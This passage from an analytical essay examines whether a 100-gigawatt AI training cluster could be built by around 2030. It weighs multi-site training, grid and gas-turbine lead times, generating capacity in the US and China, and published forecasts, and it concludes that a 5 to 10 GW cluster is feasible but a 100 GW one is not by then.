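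The method also copes better with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for data parallelism was 58% if the system could carry on without its failed chips, and 27%, the number Douillard uses for comparison, if it couldn't.

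Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model is 6,000 times larger than the one Google trained across regions, and training becomes less efficient when sites exchange updates less often. Epoch AI cites a finding by Charles and colleagues that splitting a run among eight sites with the original DiLoCo is like losing a third of the computing. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run on 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computing for the same result, so a 10 GW cluster would do the work of about 5.5 GW. Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the gap in quality narrows as models grow, so the loss may be smaller for a model of this size. But a company that can afford 10 GW of chips would do better to buy $410 million of fibre than to risk wasting several gigawatts.

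Infrequent exchange is more useful where power is intermittent. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated a run in which extra sites joined and left, as they might if capacity were free only at night. Using 16 sites instead of four for part of the run cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism. A data centre that has agreed to switch off when the grid is short of power could leave and rejoin a run in the same way.

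### Why reinforcement learning travels well

Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, needs even less communication between sites. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing is inference, used to generate the attempts, so developers can spread the work over many sites. Each site sends back text, which uses very little bandwidth, and periodically receives a new copy of the model.

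In asynchronous reinforcement learning, attempts can come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so chips can keep generating them while the next version is being sent. A site could receive all 72 trillion parameters of Epoch AI's model in an hour over a link of about 0.3 terabits a second. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the start-up Prime Intellect that used over 800 separate machines or groups of machines, generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model.

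Only the updating would then need a large, closely linked site. Serving customers can be split across sites just as easily. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that in September 2026 both companies were looking for existing sites of only 20–30 MW to meet demand for inference while their gigawatt projects were under construction.

### What companies have joined so far

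According to EPRI, Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, though the company hasn't said how far apart they were. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. That test used 3,072 GPUs, which would draw about 5 MW if they were H100s. It shows that distance itself is manageable, but provides little evidence about links a thousand times larger.

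Microsoft has gone furthest in building for training across multiple sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network connecting its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and says that large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of one facility. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart. Atlanta's capacity as of November 2026 and Wisconsin's planned capacity add up to about 2.9 GW of IT power. Microsoft hasn't announced a training run that used both sites.

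Google's new Virgo network is designed to connect up to 80,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). At 4.3 kW of facility power per GPU, those clusters would need about 0.34 GW and 4.1 GW. These are design limits, and Google hasn't said that a customer has ordered a cluster that large. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, from November 2026, still lists delay and congestion between sites as unsolved problems.

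Links between sites are improving. WhiteFiber (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, says it sent 111 terabits a second over 83 km of fibre between two sites. Epoch AI's 6 petabits a second would take about 54 such links, each many times longer.

Developers still prefer one large site if they can get it. Long links add points of failure, and fibre that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. A single site can also run any future training method, including one that needs constant communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can and to link several sites mainly above 10 GW.

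### Power abroad

China could supply a 100 GW cluster more easily than the United States. It used about 9,850 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, an average of roughly 1,120 GW and more than twice the US level. Chinese use rose by about 630 TWh that year, whereas US production rose by about 120 TWh in 2025. The cluster would use 876 TWh a year, equal to about 17 months of growth at the Chinese rate or seven years at the US rate. China also added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with a net 51 GW in the United States in 2025, but more than four-fifths of the capacity China added was wind and solar.

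Chips are scarcer than power in China. US export controls restrict its access to the most advanced ones, so the 4 GW power supply in AI 2027's Tianwan site is more plausible than the cluster of 5 million H100e.

The Gulf states have gas, money and, with American permission, access to Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use roughly a quarter of the country's average electricity output. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 GW of it and to open the first 200 MW, 4% of the campus, in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030. Bye notes that US officials worry about giving up physical control of so much computing, and suggests that American sites could train the models while foreign ones run them.

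Some companies want to put AI chips in orbit, where solar panels can generate power almost continuously. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and described adding 100 GW of computing a year. The hardware launched so far is much smaller. The start-up Starcloud, which has proposed a 5 GW data centre in orbit, launched a satellite carrying a single 700-watt H100 chip in November 2025. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

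### What many sites make easier

Spreading training across sites helps Aschenbrenner's path most. His 10 GW cluster for 2028 would no longer need a site four times the size of any due by then, though one company would have to control and connect the equivalent of the five largest planned sites. For 2030, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a single campus could reach 1–5 GW and a network of sites 2–45 GW. The top of the network range is less than half of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW for that year, but above the 25–31 GW that his 100 million H100e might need on 2030 chips.

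Spreading training across sites helps AI 2027 less, because its leading company already has its chips on several campuses. Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest that the scenario's fibre links, "worth billions", are affordable. Dean's forecast that the world will connect 33 GW of AI computing during 2027 is harder to support, and using more sites doesn't reduce that total.

Spreading a 100 GW cluster across sites doesn't change its total demand either. It would still need 876 TWh a year, or about 128 GW of plants if they all burned gas. Building abroad would take some of the load off the US grid, but the plants there would need turbines from the same manufacturers. According to Epoch AI, US grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, so smaller sites don't necessarily connect quickly. To stay below that size, a 100 GW cluster would need at least 500 sites.

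## Can a 100-gigawatt training cluster exist by around 2030?

Developers could spread a 100 GW cluster across a network of sites, although no single place could power it all. Whether it can exist by around 2030 then depends on delivery times and how long developers have left to order the equipment.

### Counting back from December 2030

Situational Awareness projects that the cluster will draw about 1 GW at the end of 2026, then 3, 10, 32 and 100 GW at the end of each following year through 2030. Each year's addition is larger than the total before it. The 2030 addition is 68 GW, or an average of 1.3 GW a week.

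The table gives the latest date on which a developer could order the power for each step. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gas plant takes at least four years to develop, even on optimistic assumptions. Turbines and generator transformers now each take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. The other columns assume 55 months for a grid connection above 200 MW, two and a half years for a large transformer, and 18 to 36 months for small on-site generators. Only the gas-plant column allows time for construction, so the actual deadlines in the others are somewhat earlier.

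| Cluster at year end | Added that year | Heavy gas plant | Grid connection | Large transformer | Small generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: 3 GW | 2 GW | December 2023 | May 2023 | mid-2025 | December 2024 to mid-2026 |
| 2028: 10 GW | 7 GW | December 2024 | May 2024 | mid-2026 | December 2025 to mid-2027 |
| 2029: 32 GW | 22 GW | December 2025 | May 2025 | mid-2027 | December 2026 to mid-2028 |
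| 2030: 100 GW | 68 GW | December 2026 | May 2026 | mid-2028 | December 2027 to mid-2029 |

By the end of November 2026, every date in the grid-connection column had passed, and a developer who applied then could expect power around mid-2031. For heavy gas plants, only the date for the last step remained, and it was a month away. Even this overstates a new buyer's options, because GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031. CSIS had warned in 2025 that a gas project ordering its equipment that year was unlikely to run before 2030.

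Developers still have time to order transformers for the last two steps if delivery takes no longer than average. If it takes four years, as some analysts report, the ordering deadline for the last step is also December 2026. Buildings are less of a problem, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

These dates apply to new orders. A cluster's owner could buy turbine slots, transformers and queue positions from companies that ordered earlier. Otherwise, the owner would have to rely on small generators. On-site plants need 30–70% spare capacity, so the 68 GW step would take 89–116 GW of small generators in one year. Factories now make perhaps a few gigawatts of them a year.

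### How much capacity countries have added in a year

The United States has added generating capacity quickly before, with a record 58 GW in 2002, of which 57 GW was gas, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025). EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and plan to add 86 GW in 2026.

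China is adding generating capacity on a much larger scale. It added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, and its total capacity rose 16.1% to 3.89 terawatts, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That implies all sources together grew by about 540 GW. By the end of October 2026 the total was 4.16 terawatts, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026).

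Some types of plant sustain a larger share of their nameplate capacity than others, so the table also estimates the average output that each year's plants could sustain. The estimates for the United States use 78% of nameplate capacity for gas, which is PJM's reliability rating, 22% for solar, a third for wind and zero for batteries. The estimates for China use 15% for solar and wind together, roughly what they achieved in 2025, when they supplied 22% of the country's electricity according to China's State Council. They use 84%, PJM's rating for coal, for all other Chinese plants.

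| Country and year | Nameplate added | Average output it could sustain | Largest parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | 58 GW | about 45 GW | 57 GW gas |
| United States, 2025 | 53 GW | about 12 GW | 27 GW solar, 15 GW batteries |
| United States, 2026 (planned) | 86 GW | about 19 GW | 43 GW solar, 24 GW batteries |
| China, 2025 | 540 GW | about 150 GW | 315 GW solar, 119 GW wind |
| China, January–October 2026 | 270 GW | about 90 GW | 124 GW solar, 70 GW wind |

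The capacity that the United States plans to add in 2026 may be a record, but it would therefore sustain less than half as much power as the capacity added in 2002. Actual additions may also fall short of the plan. Developers expected to add 64 GW in 2025 but added 53 GW, and the same shortfall in 2026 would mean about 71 GW.

If gas plants powered the cluster's growth, its 22 GW step in 2029 would require 28 GW of new plants, about half of what the whole country built in 2002. Its last step, in 2030, would require 88 GW, 1.5 times the 2002 total.

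The cumulative comparison is more favorable to Aschenbrenner. The cluster would need about 127 GW of gas plants over the four years from 2027 to 2030, and CSIS estimates that the country built over 220 GW in a similar period, the gas boom of 2001–2005. But annual additions fell to 12–21 GW in the years after 2005, according to EIA data.

No comparable expansion of generating capacity is under way. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tracked construction at 40,000 US generating units and expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. In June 2025, developers planned 18.7 GW of combined-cycle capacity by 2028 but were building only 4.3 GW of it, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year* reports that total fossil and nuclear capacity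 should fall by about 3 GW by June 2027.

The generating capacity China added in 2025 alone could have run the whole cluster with about 50 GW to spare. It included 78 GW of coal plants, according to Global Energy Monitor. Capacity also grew faster than demand, so the average Chinese plant ran for 3,119 hours in 2025, 312 fewer than the year before, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity*. But solar additions have slowed to 124 GW in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), compared with 315 GW in all of 2025.

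### Could one determined buyer do it anyway?

The best argument for the cluster is that its owner could outbid utilities for turbine production slots, because power plants cost only a few percent of what the data centres do. But outbidding utilities only moves turbines from one customer to another, and other AI companies can bid just as much. Manufacturers are expanding too slowly to make up the shortfall.

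The optimists' most recent evidence concerns small generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the shortage of heavy turbines "proved far easier than many had feared". They expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and sales of on-site equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Buyers have also begun to accept less reliability. Meta designs many of its AI data centres to run only 99% of the time, so each site needs fewer spare generators.

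The IEA, by contrast, expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030. The gap between that total and 50 GW a year is too wide for differences in definition to explain. Even if SemiAnalysis's forecast is right, the cluster's 68 GW step would be larger than the entire annual market in 2029.

Solar panels and batteries have much shorter lead times than heavy turbines, and companies are already building them in large numbers. EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) reports plans for another 54 GW of batteries by the end of 2028. But each new battery helps the grid less than the last. Four-hour batteries can cover a four-hour evening shortage, but once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages, which they can't cover.

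In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that a cluster running on its own solar panels would need 4–7 GW of them for each gigawatt of data centre. The 68 GW step would therefore need 270–480 GW, roughly as much as China installed in 2025. Patel and Dean also estimate 30,000 workers and 20,000 acres per gigawatt, although panels on fixed mounts might need only a few thousand workers and 6,000 acres.

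Flexible demand allows more use of existing plants. The US coal fleet had 188 GW of capacity at the end of 2024 but produced 42% of its maximum in 2023, down from 61% in 2014, according to CSIS. Returning to the 2014 rate would yield about 36 GW more on average. Coal plants are busiest at the summer peak, so the cluster would have to switch off then, which it could do if its training run can pause. Norris and colleagues give a larger estimate of 76 GW of new data centres if they all accept brief power cuts.

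This spare capacity probably offers the cheapest first 20 or 30 GW, but it can't supply the whole cluster because every other data centre would compete for the same spare hours. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that even perfect use of the 76 GW would cover growth only until 2028 if AI grows quickly. Over 130 GW of the coal fleet is also at least 40 years old, and running it harder brings forward expensive repairs.

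A government could use emergency powers to waive permits, keep old plants open and direct turbines to the cluster, but this would not increase the supply of turbines. Plant owners have already voluntarily delayed or cancelled more than 3.6 GW of the retirements they had planned for 2025, and CSIS expects that broad emergency orders to keep coal plants open won't be necessary.

A government could, however, combine data centres that companies have already built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If the yearly figure grows by the same percentage each year, companies will add about 215 GW between 2027 and 2030. The President could assemble 100 GW from these sites without ordering new turbines, much as the government in AI 2027 transfers rivals' computing to OpenBrain. The sites would need fast fibre links,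 which few would have at first.

This route would take nearly half of four years' new data centres away from serving customers, who pay for the construction. Without pooling, the cluster's 68 GW would be 81% of all the data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2030, leaving 16 GW for rivals, cloud customers and the owner's own products.

In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the leading company uses a fifth of its computing for training runs. At that ratio, a company with a 100 GW training cluster would need 500 GW in total, about the average combined output of all US power plants. The ratio isn't fixed, and the cluster could serve customers between training runs. But then the 100 GW would describe the company's whole fleet, which is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's.

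There might also be too few construction workers. The Abilene site has employed over 5,000 people to build 1.2 GW, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean scale this up to 417,000 people for 100 GW. The US has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so high pay could probably attract enough of them to build the data centres. The 417,000 doesn't include the crews who would build the power plants.

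A new 100 GW US cluster reserved for training therefore looks unachievable by the end of 2030. Too many of the order dates have passed, and each way of catching up uses equipment or spare capacity that other buyers also want. Pooling existing sites remains possible, but only if the country builds as many data centres as SemiAnalysis expects, far more than most forecasters expect.

### Published forecasts and proposals

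Few published forecasts put a 100 GW cluster near Aschenbrenner's date. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that staying at the forefront of AI will require clusters of 5 GW by about 2030, each probably spread over several campuses. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training run that year to draw 4–16 GW. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that all AI demand will require 75–100 GW of new US generation by 2030, mostly gas, and a 10–20% rise in gas production. Even the top of that range would power only one of Aschenbrenner's clusters, with nothing left for other AI.

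Epoch AI has been the most optimistic about what is possible. In 2024 it judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. With the hardware in its 10 GW example, that run would need 40 GW for 100 days, or 10 GW for about 13 months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that growth in energy use can continue to 2030, but lists a shortage of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

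Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, slightly below the pace the essay's cluster would need in 2030. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean modelled a future in which AI speeds up economic growth and investment grows with it. In their model, the leading company reaches Altman's pace in 2036, when AI worldwide uses twice as much power as the United States now generates.

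Plans for individual sites are smaller than 100 GW. S&P Global's *US doubles down on gas power amid data center revolution* (2026) reports that BP Energy is planning a 9.2 GW gas plant for a data centre, and Dubach puts Meta's planned Hyperion site at 7.5 GW. The Homer City plant in Pennsylvania will have up to 4.5 GW of gas turbines for one campus, according to Fortune (2025). Other proposals include 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, 5 GW in Brazil and Fermi America's 17 GW in Texas. The six plans total 48 GW, less than half of what the cluster would need, and belong to different companies in three countries.

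S&P Global counts 155 GW of fossil-fuelled plants that utilities plan to build in the United States. The cluster would need 128 GW of gas plants, more than four-fifths of that total, which is meant to serve all the utilities' customers.

### Smaller clusters

The table below repeats the calculation for smaller targets to show the size at which the schedule no longer fails. Each row starts from 1 GW at the end of 2026 and grows by a constant factor to the end of 2030. The last column compares the total increase with the firm capacity the whole country is likely to add in those four years, which is 60–80 GW at SemiAnalysis's estimate of 15–20 GW a year.

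| Target for 2030 | Growth per year | Added in 2030 | Gas plants for that year's addition | Share of US firm additions, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 1.5-fold | 1.7 GW | 2 GW | 5–7% |
| 10 GW | 1.8-fold | 4.4 GW | 6 GW | 11–15% |
| 30 GW | 2.3-fold | 17 GW | 22 GW | 36–48% |
| 100 GW | 3.2-fold | 68 GW | 88 GW | 124–165% |

A 5 GW cluster looks achievable. Fairwater Wisconsin should reach about 2.7 GW in 2028, and two sites of that size would be enough. A 10 GW cluster is harder, but a rich company could order small generators for most of it in 2027 and 2028. SpaceX hopes to add almost as much in 2027 alone, though that capacity would serve all its uses and customers.

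Power supply becomes a problem again at 30 GW, because the 17 GW needed in 2030 would take most of that year's new firm capacity nationwide. If the owner used small generators instead, it would need 22–29 GW of them, about as much on-site gas capacity as the IEA expects worldwide by then. A single company would probably become unable to power its cluster somewhere between 10 and 30 GW, unless SemiAnalysis is right about on-site equipment or the government gives the cluster priority.

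The 30 GW row also applies to Aschenbrenner's cluster, because its 100 million H100e would need 25–31 GW on 2030 hardware. Even without his power figure, the computing he projects would need at least about the most power one company could supply by his date.

### Later dates

With more time, the cluster can grow more slowly, and its owner can spread the work more evenly by building power plants before the chips arrive. The table applies both approaches to 100 GW.

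| 100 GW by the end of | Growth per year | Added in the last year | Added each year at an even pace | Last order date for heavy gas plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.2-fold | 68 GW | 25 GW | December 2026 |
| 2032 | 2.2-fold | 54 GW | 17 GW | December 2028 |
| 2035 | 1.7-fold | 40 GW | 11 GW | December 2031 |

The 2032 path requires growth slightly slower than the largest sites have achieved since 2024. But even if the additions were spread evenly, it would use at least four-fifths of the firm capacity the country now expects to add each year. It becomes plausible only if construction returns to the rate of 2001–2005, when developers added about 34 GW of firm gas capacity a year. The owner would also have to reserve turbines for 2031 and 2032 very soon, while manufacturers are still selling them.

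By 2035, the cluster would take about a third of the capacity built at that rate. Small reactors could also help by then, since CSIS expects them to contribute significantly by the mid-2030s, and so could new transmission lines, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think will probably expand greatly in the 2030s. A large reactor begun at the end of 2026 would be about a year too late if it took a decade to build.

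Money and chips are separate limits, and either could stop a cluster that had all the power it needed.

If efficiency keeps improving by 26–40% a year, the 100 million H100e that Aschenbrenner expected a trillion dollars to buy would need only 13–19 GW in 2032 and 5–10 GW in 2035. A company could then get that much computing in the early 2030s from a cluster not much larger than the 10 GW one that looks possible for 2030. A 100 GW cluster in 2035 would hold 1–2 billion H100e, at least ten times as many.
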